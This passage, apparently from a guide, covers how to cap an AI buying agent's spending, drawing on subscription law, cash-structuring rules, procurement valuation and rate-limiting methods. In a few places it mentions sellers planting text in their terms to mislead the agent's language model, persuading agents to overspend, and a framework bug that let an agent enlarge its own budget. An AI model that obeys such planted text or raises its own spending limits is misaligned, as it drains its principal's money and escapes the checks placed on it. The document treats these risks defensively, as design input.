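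The FTC accused Amazon of violating ROSCA by enrolling millions of people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025, on the fourth day of the trial, for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The FTC estimated that 35 million consumers had been affected. During enrollment, Amazon must now disclose the cost of Prime, the date and frequency of charges, whether the membership renews and how to cancel it. It must also provide a clear button for declining Prime and let customers cancel by the method they used to sign up.

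An agent needs nearly the same facts to calculate a commitment value, so disclosures written for people should help agents too. But the Prime settlement doesn't cover other companies' subscriptions. It also does little for a principal whose agent reads a clear page and signs up anyway. The FTC's case was about missing consent, and a seller could argue that an authorized agent had consented.

The UK is preparing a more detailed regime under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which defines a subscription contract broadly enough to include recurring supplies and trials that convert to a higher price. The government put the regulations needed to start the regime before Parliament on 19 October 2026, and they are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both Houses must approve them first, according to Gowling WLG's *The Countdown Is On* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's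 *New UK Subscription Contracts Regime Ready To Go On 1 January 2027* (2026) explains that the regulations will cover contracts consumers enter into on or after 1 January, but not older contracts that renew after that date.

Sellers will have to state the main terms together before sign-up, including how much they will charge and how often. They will have to send reminders before a trial becomes a full subscription, and about every six months for monthly subscriptions. They will also have to let people who signed up online cancel online. Consumers will have 14 days to cancel after signing up, and another 14 after a trial converts or a contract renews for a year or more.

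None of this would help the company in the example, because the regime protects only individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their business. It does not cover subscriptions between businesses (Mondaq, *UK Subscription Contract Rules Now Start In January 2027*).

Several of the protections could fail in practice when an agent signs up on an individual's behalf. For online contracts, the Act requires the consumer's final step to include an express acknowledgement of the duty to pay. If the seller leaves this out, the contract doesn't bind the consumer. It is unclear whether an agent's click counts as the consumer's acknowledgement. If it does, the agent can satisfy the requirement without the consumer knowing. Otherwise, the consumer may have a good defense, but would have to argue it against a seller who has already taken the money.

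The 14 days also help only if somebody notices the contract in time. For digital content, a consumer gives up the first cancellation period by consenting to immediate supply and acknowledging the loss of the right, and an agent trying to finish a task quickly might do both. Reminders can come late or go unread. A person paying $49 a month with no trial would have paid $294 before the first six-monthly reminder fell due, and if the agent gave its own email address at sign-up, the reminder might go to an inbox that nobody opens.

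### Turning payment terms into a decision

A company can achieve most of what these laws are meant to do by checking the terms, in five steps, before the agent agrees to them.

1. **Extract the payment schedule.** The agent asks the seller for every charge and its date, the end of any introductory price, the renewal terms, the ceiling on metered use, the notice period and the cost of leaving. It records a missing answer as unknown, not as zero.

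2. **Compute the commitment value.** Ordinary software does the addition, using a horizon that the company has set and the agent cannot change.

3. **Check that figure instead of the first charge.** For the design tool, the checker compares $2,190 with the $500 cap and sends the purchase to the manager. If she approves it, the checker stores the schedule and compares each later charge with it, so that a charge of $249 where the schedule has $199 does not go through unnoticed.

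4. **Refuse or escalate if the schedule has no upper bound.** A metered service with no ceiling has no finite commitment value, and neither does a contract that lets the seller raise the price while the buyer is unable to leave. The agent can first ask for a ceiling. At $100 a month, for instance, a year of metered use costs at most $1,200, and the manager has a number to consider.

5. **Log a cancellation date.** Suppose a 30-day trial starts on March 3, the first full charge falls on April 2, and the seller requires two days' notice. The last safe day to cancel is March 31, and a week's margin brings that forward to March 24.

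The weakest step is extracting the payment schedule. Unlike the price, which is in the payment request, the schedule is often only in the seller's terms, so a language model has to read them. The model may miss a renewal clause, or the seller may have planted text that describes a subscription as a single purchase. Taking the schedule from structured data is safer when the seller provides it, and some payment protocols have fields for recurring charges.

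Where there is only text, the checker could cautiously count any payment to a software seller as twelve monthly charges, unless structured data or a person confirms that it is a single charge. The model's reading of the text could then raise the figure but never lower it. The drawback is that a one-off purchase of $60 would count as $720 and go to the manager. A company that buys a lot of cheap software might therefore keep a list of sellers it trusts to charge once.

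A named person should also be responsible for the cancellation date, which should be stored in a system that keeps running after the agent's task has ended. If that person has not chosen to keep the tool by March 24, software should cancel it, because a reminder alone would rely on the same attention that the subscribers in the card study lacked. Even if the company closes the card, it should give the seller notice, because the seller may still claim the money, and Einav and colleagues note that some sellers may receive a customer's new card details automatically. The company should keep the seller's confirmation of the cancellation and have the checker refuse any later charge under that contract.

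## How anti-structuring and procurement rules add payments together

Some legal duties apply only to amounts above a threshold, and people can avoid them by paying in parts, so banks and public buyers have long had to decide when several small payments count as one large one. US banks add up the cash that one person handles in a day, public buyers add up everything that serves one need, and European banks add up what a customer has spent since the last identity check.

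### Cash deposits over $10,000

US banks must file a currency transaction report with the government when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The reports help investigators trace the proceeds of crime. If banks looked at each deposit separately, a customer with $12,000 could avoid the report by depositing $6,000 twice.

eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the regulation as it stood in August 2026, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank has to include all its US branches. Deposits at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count toward the next business day. Cash in and cash out have separate totals, so a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal don't trigger a report.

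Suppose a restaurant owner has $12,000 in cash and makes three deposits of $4,000.

| Where and when she deposits the money | Report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three branches of one bank, all on Tuesday | Yes | The bank's total for the day is $12,000 |
| One bank, on Saturday, Sunday and Monday | Yes | All three deposits count as Monday's |
| One bank, on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday | No | The total for each day is $4,000 |
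| Three different banks, all on Tuesday | No | Each bank knows of only $4,000 |

A separate offence covers the splits that the daily total misses. Section 5324 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to anyone who causes or tries to cause a bank not to file a report "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The offence has no minimum amount and can span several banks and days. FindLaw's text of the section gives a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

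Whether the restaurant owner has broken the law depends on why she made separate deposits. The bank's records look the same if she deposits the $4,000 she takes in each day, which is legal, or if she had all $12,000 on Tuesday and spread it over three days to avoid the report, which is a crime. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors also had to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year.

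Banks must also file a suspicious activity report on transactions that total at least $5,000 if they suspect, among other things, that the customer arranged them to evade the reporting rules. The deposits from Tuesday to Thursday could qualify, because they total $12,000 at one bank. If the owner used three banks, none of them would have to file, since each would know of only $4,000. US regulators said in October 2025 that banks need not file a report merely because a customer's deposits come near $10,000.

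Software can calculate the daily total without judging anyone's motives. A suspicious activity report requires judgment, but it can cover patterns that last for weeks.

### When two customers count as one

A bank can add up one person's transactions only if it can tell which ones are theirs. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, explains how to do this in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012). If a man deposits $5,000 in his own account and later that day deposits $6,000 in his employer's, a bank that knows he made both deposits must report $11,000. Transactions that benefit the same person can also count together, whoever makes them.

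This second test is harder to apply when one owner has several businesses. Banks have to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent unless the facts show otherwise, such as when the businesses share staff and an address or one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. In FinCEN's example, two companies have the same owner and address and repeatedly mix their money. If one deposits $6,000 and the other $5,000 on the same day, the bank reports $11,000.

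A company can use the same clues to decide whether two sellers are really one business, but it doesn't have to start from the same presumption. Wrongly treating two sellers as one would, at worst, send a purchase to the manager unnecessarily. Once a bank decides that two businesses aren't independent, it adds their transactions together from then on. A company should also include its past payments to both sellers, because it has already spent that money.

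The rule also covers only transactions the bank knows about. In a case put to FinCEN, a customer went to two local agents of a money transfer firm on the same day and gave each $7,000 in cash to send to the same person. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the firm knew about both. The four departments' buying agents in the monitor example were in much the same position as the two local agents.

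### Splitting purchases in the US government

US federal officials can follow simpler rules for small purchases. According to the General Services Administration (GSA), the micro-purchase threshold has been $15,000 and the simplified acquisition threshold $350,000 since October 1, 2025. An official can usually make a purchase up to the micro-purchase threshold without asking for competing quotes. So an office that needs twelve laptops at $1,800 each, or $21,600 in all, could avoid seeking competing quotes by placing two orders of $10,800.

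*Part 13* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, forbids this in its March 2026 edition. Officials may not break up a requirement worth more than either threshold into smaller purchases "merely to" use the simplified procedures or avoid the rules for larger purchases. A requirement is what the office needs, so the ban applies whether the office buys the laptops from one shop or four. The word "merely" allows purchases that are separate for some other reason. If the office buys six laptops in March and six more for unexpected hires in June, it has not split a requirement, because each purchase meets a separate need.

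*Part 13* also counts options, which are rights to buy more later. An official can include them only if the purchase and all its options together stay within the limit for the simplified procedures. It also advises officials to ask for quotes on related items together, such as spare parts for vehicles. If a company followed that advice for the server in the earlier example, its agent would ask for one quote for the case, memory and disks, and the $1,300 total would go to the manager.

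The government is rewriting the FAR, and the new wording on micro-purchases is less clear. In the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, Part 12, which covers commercial products and services, bans dividing requirements worth more than "a threshold identified in this subpart" merely to use a specific procedure. The surrounding passage mentions the simplified acquisition threshold and a $9 million ceiling but not the micro-purchase threshold, and the new micro-purchase rules contain no ban of their own. Part 13, which now covers only noncommercial purchases, bans splitting purchases to stay under the simplified acquisition threshold but not the micro-purchase threshold. An official could therefore argue that the new text no longer forbids splitting the laptop order, although an agency's own purchasing rules may still forbid it.

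Virtually all federal agencies have already adopted the new text as a temporary departure from the FAR, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The FAR Council proposed permanent versions of both parts on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19. Under the proposal, Part 12 would contain the micro-purchase procedures for commercial products and services, according to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two*. A company that writes its own ban on splitting can avoid the uncertainty by naming every limit the ban covers.

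Federal agencies also use blanket purchase agreements, which resemble a buying agent's spending authority. The agency sets up a kind of charge account with a supplier and lists the people who may order from it. *FAR Overhaul* requires the agreement to set a dollar limit for each purchase, but makes a limit on the total optional. Without a limit on the total, the agreement has the same weakness as the company's $500 cap. The agency must review the agreement at least once a year, but a year's spending may have gone through by then.

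For services that charge by the hour, the same text requires a ceiling price that the contractor "exceeds at its own risk." A company could put a similar term in the orders its agent places, so that the seller would bear any cost above the ceiling.

### How the EU values a contract

Article 5 of the EU's procurement directive, Directive 2014/24, uses the estimated value of the whole purchase before tax. That value determines whether a public buyer must follow the full EU procedure. Since January 2026, the threshold for most central government purchases of goods and services has been €140,000. The article's rules for calculating the value are also useful at a much smaller scale, and this table applies them to a company's purchases.

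| What Article 5 counts | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Options and renewals in the contract documents | A $480 annual licence with two optional renewals | $1,440 |
| Every lot of the same purchase | Four lots of three monitors, $450 each | $1,800 |
| Similar regular purchases over 12 months | $60 of toner every two weeks | $1,560 |
| Purchases by all the buyer's departments | $450 of monitors for each of four departments | $1,800 |
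| 48 months of an open-ended service with no total price | A $49 monthly subscription | $2,352 |

The rule for departments has an exception that lets a department calculate its values separately if it is independently responsible for its own purchasing. If a company copied this exception for its buying agents, purchases split among such departments would again not be added together.

The directive's rule on splitting is stricter than the FAR's. A public buyer may not choose a calculation method with the intention of avoiding the directive. But subdividing a purchase is banned if it has the effect of avoiding the directive, whatever the buyer intended, unless there are objective reasons for the division. An official can therefore break the EU rule by splitting a purchase through carelessness.

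Counting options also helps with staged upselling, but only if the contract documents list the later purchases. If the seller of the $420 scheduling software had listed installation, a warranty and training as options, the purchase would have counted as $1,150 from the start.

The 48-month rule applies to service contracts that have no total price and either no fixed term or a term longer than 48 months. Under this rule, the $49 subscription is worth four times as much as it was over the 12-month horizon used earlier. With the company's $500 cap, the agent could accept open-ended subscriptions of up to $41.66 a month if they were valued over 12 months, but only up to $10.41 a month if they were valued over 48.

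Such a high valuation makes more sense for a public buyer than it might for a company. A government office that overestimates a contract has to follow a more demanding procedure, but it can still buy the service. If a company's limit checker refuses every purchase above the cap, it will wrongly decline any purchase that only an overestimate puts over the cap.

### Small payments without an identity check

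EU law requires banks to check a customer's identity in two independent ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, for most electronic payments the customer starts. Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets banks skip this check for small payments, but limits how many in a row can go through without it.

Article 11 limits each contactless payment in a shop to €50. In addition, the customer's earlier contactless payments since the last check must either total no more than €150 or number no more than five. Article 16 sets the same kinds of limits for online payments, at €30 each and either €100 in total or five earlier payments.

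Either condition turns a per-payment limit into a limit on the sum. Five contactless payments of up to €50 can total at most €250. The condition based on the total is stricter, but it still allows up to €200, because the regulation's wording counts only previous payments toward the €150 limit. A customer who has spent exactly €150 can therefore make one more payment of €50. A limit checker should add the proposed payment before it compares the total with the limit.

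Once the customer passes an identity check, both counts restart from zero. The rule limits what a thief can spend with a stolen card before having to prove an identity, but not what the customer spends in a month. A company could use the same method by letting its agent spend $1,500 and then asking a manager to approve another $1,500. This would limit spending between approvals, as long as the agent could not approve its own reset, but the total would have no limit if the manager approved every request without looking.

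No EU law has replaced these exemptions yet. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but it will apply only after a transition period of more than a year. New technical standards under that regulation could then change the amounts.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What it adds up | Period | Whose payments it joins | Does intent matter? | What happens above the threshold |
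|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US currency transaction report | Cash in, or cash out | One business day | Those by or for one person, as far as the bank knows | No | The bank files a report |
| US structuring offence | Cash transactions meant to avoid a report | None fixed | Those that are part of the evasion, even at several banks | Yes | No threshold: any amount can lead to prosecution |
| US suspicious activity report | Suspicious transactions | None fixed | Related ones at the same bank | The bank needs a suspicion, not proof | The bank reports its suspicion |
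| FAR ban on splitting | Purchases that serve one requirement | As long as the need lasts | Those of the office with the need | Yes, because of "merely to" | The office must use a fuller procedure |
| EU procurement valuation | The whole contract, with options and renewals | The contract's term, or 48 months if open-ended | Those of all departments, with an exception for independent ones | Mostly no, because the effect is enough | The buyer must use the full EU procedure |
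| EU small-payment exemptions | Earlier payments without an identity check | Since the last check | Those of one customer | No | The bank checks the customer's identity |

### How far the comparison goes

Crossing one of these thresholds leads to a form, a fuller procedure or an identity check, but doesn't limit how much anyone can spend or deposit. The restaurant owner can still deposit $12,000, and the government office can still buy twelve laptops. A limit checker can refuse the payment outright, which protects the company's money better but makes mistakes more serious.

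Lawmakers can therefore add payments together broadly. A company can do the same if its checker sends doubtful purchases to a manager, because an unnecessary referral takes only a few minutes of her time. It might count an open-ended subscription as 48 months of payments. If the checker refuses purchases outright, a narrower total would work better, such as what the company has already spent or is obliged to pay.

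A depositor who structures cash knows the total and hides it from the bank to avoid triggering a reporting duty. A company that uses a buying agent may not know the total itself, and the limit exists to protect it from a seller or from its own agent. The company therefore has good reason to want the payments counted, and it can require all its agents, accounts and cards to report to one checker. A bank cannot make a customer disclose deposits at other banks, which is why the restaurant owner could avoid both kinds of report by using three banks.

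Since the company only wants to limit its own spending, it doesn't need to prove intent either. A structuring conviction can lead to prison, and US authorities have seized money from businesses that turned out to have done nothing wrong. But a limit checker that stops a fifth $450 order only delays a purchase, whatever caused the split. If the company wants to accuse the seller of fraud, it will need evidence of intent, which a total over a limit doesn't provide.

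Thresholds also change behavior, and public buyers' purchases tend to cluster just below them. A seller that has worked out the company's $500 per-transaction cap can likewise price its offers just below it. Knowing the total limit helps a seller less, because splitting a sale into smaller payments doesn't reduce its total.

A limit checker is at a disadvantage to the institutions that enforce these rules because it has access only to its own principal's payments. Suppose a seller adds an unexplained $5 charge to the bills of 10,000 companies. The seller collects $50,000, but each company's checker detects only $5. The seller's bank or the card network is much better placed to notice the scheme. A company would have to compare records with other customers, since a limit on its own total would not expose it.

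The checker also has less information than a bank about who receives the money. Banks must identify their customers, but a company can match trading names that share a tax number or bank details only if it asks each new seller for them. Even then, two separate companies with the same owner could look unrelated.

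## Choosing total, time-windowed and per-counterparty caps

A company that wants to limit its agent's total spending has to choose what to add up and over what period, as the banks and public buyers do. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose three $90 purchases in one day each pass a $100 cap but together exceed a $250 daily limit. The paper proposes adding a check on the total.

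The table lists the main kinds of cap. ΣV is the sum of the commitment values. A $49 monthly subscription, for example, has a commitment value of $588 over a 12-month horizon. The $500 per-transaction cap still applies alongside each one in the table.

| Cap | Rule | Example | Most the agent can spend in any 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total per grant | ΣV under one grant ≤ *B* | $2,000 | $2,000 per grant |
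| Fixed window | ΣV in each window ≤ *W* | $2,000 per calendar month | $6,000 |
| Rolling window | ΣV in any 30 days ≤ *W* | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Token bucket | ΣV in any *T* days ≤ *b* + *rT* | $1,000 plus $50 a day | $2,500 |
| Per counterparty | ΣV for each seller ≤ *K* | $800 in any 30 days | $800 × the number of sellers |
| Count | Number of purchases ≤ *N* | 10 in any 30 days | $5,000, at $500 each |
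| Per category | ΣV in each category ≤ *G* | $700 in any 30 days for each of three | $2,100, if the agent can buy nothing else |

### A total for each grant of authority

Suppose the manager gives the agent $2,000 to equip a new office. If the agent splits the purchases by seller, date, component or payment method, the checker still adds them to one total and blocks any purchase that would take it past $2,000. Subscriptions and deposits can't get around the cap either, if the checker counts the amount each one commits the manager to pay. A total cap is the hardest of the three caps to get around because the total never resets to zero.

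A $2,000 total cap applies to only one grant, so five grants would let the agent spend $10,000. The agent therefore must not be able to open new grants. Each grant also needs an expiry date. Otherwise, a persuasive seller could get the agent to spend in October what was left over from an office project in March.

A total cap suits a task that ends. For continuing work, such as buying supplies, someone has to keep renewing the cap. If the agent spends $1,500 a month, it uses up a $2,000 total in about 40 days, and every later purchase is falsely declined until the manager renews the grant. If she is on vacation, the agent may be unable to order anything for two weeks.

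### Calendar months and rolling windows

A fixed window renews the budget on a set date. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents that buy access to online services, uses a one-day window.

With a limit of $2,000 per calendar month, the agent can spend $2,000 on January 31 and another $2,000 on February 1. Limits on web traffic have the same gap. Vercel, a web hosting company, describes a limit of five requests a minute that lets through ten in about two seconds, five just before the minute resets and five just after.

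Calendar months have an even worse case. In an ordinary year, the 30 days from January 31 to March 1 touch three months, so the agent could spend $6,000 in that time. More generally, any *L* days (two or more) can touch this many windows of *w* days, each with its own budget:

⌊(*L* − 2) / *w*⌋ + 2

A limit of $500 per calendar week can allow $3,000 in 30 days, rather than roughly $2,000, because 30 days can touch six weeks. Fireblocks recommends keeping an agent's wallet small and refilling it on a schedule. If the company refills it to $500 every Monday, the wallet works like a weekly limit and has the same worst case.

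The time of day when a limit resets also matters. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, all date-based limits on its cards start at midnight UTC, which is 4 or 5 p.m. in San Francisco. A company there with a $500 daily limit could lose $1,000 in one afternoon, half before the reset and half after. Stripe's guide to cards for agents describes the same limits as covering "a rolling period," but a set starting time suggests a fixed window. A company should find out which it has before assuming that it can lose at most $500 in any 24 hours.

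A rolling window stops an agent from spending one month's budget just before a monthly reset and the next month's just after. Before approving a purchase, the checker adds its amount to everything spent in the last 30 days. With a $2,000 cap, spending $2,000 on January 31 therefore blocks all further spending until March 2. The agent can still spend $4,000 in 31 days by using the whole budget on the first day and again on the last. Over a year the choice of window hardly matters, since both kinds allow at most $26,000 in any 365 days.

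The checker needs the date and amount of every payment to calculate an exact rolling total, whereas a fixed window needs only one number. Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes estimating the rolling total from two counters, one each for the current and previous fixed windows. Suppose the cap is $2,000 and the agent spent $2,000 in the previous 30-day window and $300 in the first ten days of this one. Two thirds of the previous window still falls within the last 30 days, so the estimate is $1,633. But if the agent spent the whole $2,000 on that window's last day, the true total is $2,300, and the checker would wrongly allow another $367. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to the limits software library, recommends the exact method where accuracy matters and the extra memory is acceptable. Storing a few hundred purchases a month takes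 almost no memory, so a company has little reason to estimate.

A rolling window also causes more false declines. If the agent spends $400 in the first half of January, $1,100 in the second half, $1,100 in the first half of February and $400 in the second, both months total $1,500. But the 30 days in the middle total about $2,200, so a rolling $2,000 cap would decline a purchase that a calendar-month cap would allow. The remaining budget is also harder to predict under a rolling cap, because each purchase counts against it for 30 days.

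### A budget that refills every day

Internet engineers use a method called a token bucket to limit traffic without forbidding bursts. For spending, the bucket holds up to *b* dollars and refills at *r* dollars a day until full. Each purchase is deducted from the balance, and the checker refuses any purchase that exceeds it. *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, states that the total over any period of *T* days is at most *rT* + *b*.

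The agent can spend at most *b* + *rT* in a period of length *T*. Its spending equals the starting balance plus the refills, minus any overflow and the balance left at the end, and the starting balance is at most *b* and the refills at most *rT*. With *b* = $1,000 and *r* = $50 a day, the agent can spend up to $2,500 in 30 days. In two days it can spend up to $1,100, compared with $4,000 under the calendar cap.

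Bursts of purchases cause false declines here. After the agent empties the bucket, it has to wait ten days before it can make a $500 purchase, and it can never make a purchase larger than *b*. The refill also has to be higher than average spending. A refill of $50 a day matches the company's expected $1,500 a month, but some of it overflows in quiet weeks, so over a year the checker would refuse purchases the company had budgeted for. A refill of $60 a day leaves some slack but raises the 30-day bound to $2,800. Cloudflare's engineers similarly complained that the two settings are not always easy to tune.

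Two buckets can run together, one to limit short bursts and one to limit long-term spending. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, works through such a pair for network traffic, and Aboul-Magd's *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging* gives the combined bound, which for any period is the smaller of the two buckets' bounds. If the company adds a second bucket of $500 that refills by $250 a day, the agent can spend at most $750 in one day instead of $1,050, while the 30-day bound stays at $2,500.

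When each agent has its own bucket, the limits add up. According to the textbook, *N* flows that each obey the same limit can together reach *N* times the rate and *N* times the burst. Five agents, each with a $2,500 bound, can spend $12,500 in total if they all use their full allowance in the same period.

### Limits for each seller

A per-counterparty cap of $800 would have stopped the software seller in the earlier example from collecting $1,150 in four charges. This type of cap works against any method that relies on repeated charges from one seller, including staged upselling and double charging. It doesn't limit the agent's total spending, because the agent can still buy from other sellers.

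One seller can also operate under several names. An owner with four seller names can collect $800 under each, for a total of $3,200. Kurady and colleagues list aliases and multiple accounts among the things that prevent a checker from calculating the right total. Storing more payment history doesn't correct a total that groups the payments wrongly.

A company should therefore count sellers by something that costs money to duplicate. Let's Encrypt (2025), which issues free security certificates to websites, had this problem because it asked for neither contact details nor email verification. It chose to limit certificates per registered domain because these domains are scarce and cost money. The owner of example.co.uk can create new.blog.example.co.uk for free, so both count toward the same limit. Sellers can add trading names just as easily. Bank accounts and tax numbers are harder to multiply,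 though a determined seller could still set up four companies.

Counting by bank account can also group unrelated sellers together. Hundreds of shops on an online marketplace may receive money through the marketplace's account, so an $800 cap on that account would soon block ordinary orders. The company would have to count those purchases by each shop's tax number, if the marketplace reveals it.

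An approved-seller list avoids most of this work. The agent buys only from sellers that someone at the company has checked, so a new trading name gains nothing. However, the agent can't use a cheaper shop that it finds on the day, and each attempt is a false decline or a job for the manager. A compromise is to let all unlisted sellers share one cap. If *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on are the caps for the approved sellers and *U* is the shared cap, the most the agent can spend in a period is

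*K*₁ + *K*₂ + … + *U*

With *U* at $500, four new counterparties with the same owner can collect at most $500 in total instead of $3,200, even if the company doesn't know they are related.

Equal caps would harm the company's main supplier. If the office normally spends $1,100 of its monthly $1,500 with that supplier, an $800 cap blocks part of a normal month's orders. The agent may then buy the rest elsewhere at a higher price. The company needs a higher cap for that supplier, which also gives the supplier more room to overcharge.

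Banks can similarly vary limits by customer on FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* explains that they can limit the value and frequency of payments for different customer groups, and suggests, for example, a higher cumulative threshold for business customers and a lower one for new account holders. A company could likewise start every new seller on a low cap and raise it after several orders arrive as promised. But a patient seller can earn the higher cap before abusing it, so raising a seller's cap should not raise the overall cap.

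### Counts, categories and needs

A limit of *N* purchases restricts total spending only loosely, to *N* times the per-transaction cap, and if *N* is low, the agent soon can't make even small purchases. Purchase counts are more useful for catching software faults. An agent that normally buys twice a day and suddenly makes 40 purchases in an hour has probably entered a loop, even if each purchase costs a few cents and the total is far below any cap.

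Category caps let the company budget $700 each for software and office equipment, so spending on one can't use up the other's budget. On Stripe's cards, each limit leaves spending outside its own categories unrestricted, so the company also needs a list of allowed categories or an overall limit. A card payment's category also describes the seller's line of business rather than the item. The same monitor could therefore count as office supplies from one shop and electronics from another, which would divide a split order between two caps.

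A cap on each need stops purchases split across sellers better than a per-counterparty cap does. If the company allows $500 for monitors, a second $450 order fails whichever seller the agent uses. This is a total cap limited to one purpose, and it relies on the company's own label for the request. The drawback is that someone has to estimate a price for every need in advance.

When several caps apply, the checker should require a purchase to pass all of them. Stripe applies the most restrictive limit, and Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, which covers payments for AI models, blocks a request if any rule is over budget. *AESP* instead approves a payment if any of the agent's policies permits it. That suits permissions such as "pay this seller up to $100," but a company that adds a strict policy to a generous one gains no protection.

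The company also has to check whether a cap covers a group or each member. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which the spending caps in a business unit's policy apply to each person, so a $2,000 cap lets a unit of five spend $10,000. *AESP* keeps separate limits for each digital currency and doesn't convert between them, so limits of $500 a day in each of three dollar-backed currencies allow a total of $1,500 a day.

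### How often a cap refuses legitimate purchases

The company can estimate its false declines from how much its legitimate spending varies. Suppose monthly legitimate spending roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of $1,500 and a standard deviation of $300. A $2,000 cap is 1.67 standard deviations above the mean, so legitimate spending would exceed it in about 4.8% of months.

| Monthly cap | Months in which the cap refuses something legitimate | Chance of at least one such month in a year | Room above average spending |
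|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | 15.9% | 87% | $300 |
| $2,000 | 4.8% | 44% | $500 |
| $2,200 | 1.0% | 11% | $700 |
| $2,500 | 0.04% | 0.5% | $1,000 |

The last column is roughly what a dishonest seller could take in an average month without using budget that other purchases need. Raising the cap from $2,000 to $2,200 prevents a false decline in 3.8% of months and puts another $200 at risk. If a month with a false decline costs the company $50 in delays and staff time, the higher cap saves an average of $1.90 a month. If there is a 1% chance each month that someone drains the whole budget, the higher cap also adds an average of $2 a month in losses. At those figures the two caps are about equally good, and a company that has to stop production when an order is refused should choose the higher one.

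*AESP* sets a target of blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate requests. That is a rate per purchase, while the 4.8% in the table is a rate per month. For an agent that makes 20 legitimate purchases a month, a 5% rate means one is blocked or escalated each month on average. If these refusals were independent, about 64% of months would contain at least one.

The estimate also needs more data than most companies will have. With 12 months of records and a measured standard deviation of $300, the true value could plausibly be between about $210 and $510. At $510, a $2,000 cap would block at least one purchase in 16% of months. The records should include purchases that an earlier cap blocked, because leaving them out makes the company's needs look steadier than they are.

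The bell-curve assumption fails when spending is lumpy. Suppose the company spends about $1,417 in a typical month, with a standard deviation of $117, but several annual licences worth $1,000 in total renew every March. Monthly spending over the year still has a mean of $1,500 and a standard deviation of $300. A $2,000 cap would now refuse at least one charge almost every March, or in 8.3% of months, and a $2,200 cap would do so in 8.1%.

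Raising the cap to $2,700 would let the renewals through, but it would also increase exposure by $700 in each of the other eleven months. It would be better to give the licences their own $1,000 grant each March. With the licences excluded, a monthly cap of $1,800 would block a charge in fewer than one month in a thousand, making it both safer and less disruptive than the $2,000 cap.

### When one purchase uses up another's budget

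A shared cap limits the loss from bad purchases, but once they use it up, it also blocks legitimate ones. Suppose a faulty loop buys the same $5 data report 360 times in the first week of the month. The total stays under the $2,000 monthly cap, but only $200 is left for three weeks of shipping, hosting and supplies. A seller's add-ons can also use up the cap, and a hostile seller might add them on purpose to stop the company from buying from a rival.

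Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets for AI model usage and found that a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan searched for overruns, so the collection shows that they recur in independent projects but not how common they are. A checker that overestimates costs can also tie up money that hasn't been spent. Khan's software sets aside an estimated cost before each model call, and by default it set aside four to six times the actual cost. At five times, purchases worth $400 would tie up the whole $2,000 until their final prices were known.

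Network engineers have dealt with the same problem. Wroclawski's standard says that putting all traffic into one shared pool is not enough unless something stops flows that exceed their allowance from starving the others. The textbook chapter on token buckets describes how to protect phone calls on a shared connection by limiting all other traffic, which leaves the remaining capacity free for calls. A company can likewise reserve $400 of its $2,000 for hosting and shipping by limiting all other spending to $1,600.

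Reserving money can cause more false declines, because one part of the budget can run out while another still has money left. Suppose the company's spending consists of two independent halves, each with a mean of $750 and a standard deviation of $212. Together they have the same $1,500 mean and $300 standard deviation as before. If the company divides its $2,000 cap into two caps of $1,000, the share of months with a false decline rises from 4.8% to 22%. To get back to 4.8%, it would need to raise the two caps to about $2,340 in total. Reservations therefore work best for a few essential purchases with predictable costs.

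If an agent hands work to other agents, their budgets should come out of its own. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, subtracts whatever a second agent receives from the first agent's budget, so that they can't both spend it. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount. *AESP* also takes sub-agents' limits out of the parent's remaining budget.

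The checker can send a purchase that exceeds the cap to the manager instead of refusing it. She can then approve the web hosting and ask why the agent bought 360 reports. But the agent can now spend up to the cap plus whatever she approves, so the limit depends on her attention. *AESP* warns of approval fatigue, in which someone who receives, say, 50 requests in half an hour starts approving them without looking. The company should therefore limit the requests too, for instance by pausing the agent after five in a day.

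A warning before the budget runs out gives her more time, but it can come too often. Stripe's guide suggests an alert at a level such as 80% of the monthly limit, which is $1,600 on a $2,000 cap. With the spending pattern above, that alert would go off in 37% of months when nothing was wrong. Spending reaches $1,600 by the 15th much less often, so that gives her a better reason to look.

An agent that reaches a cap may also be able to keep working with fewer options. Cloudflare's customers can switch to a cheaper AI model when the budget for an expensive one runs out. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, someone who has used up the budget for one family of models can still use the others. Similarly, a buying agent could be blocked from buying from new sellers after spending $1,600 but still reorder from approved ones.

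### One month under four caps

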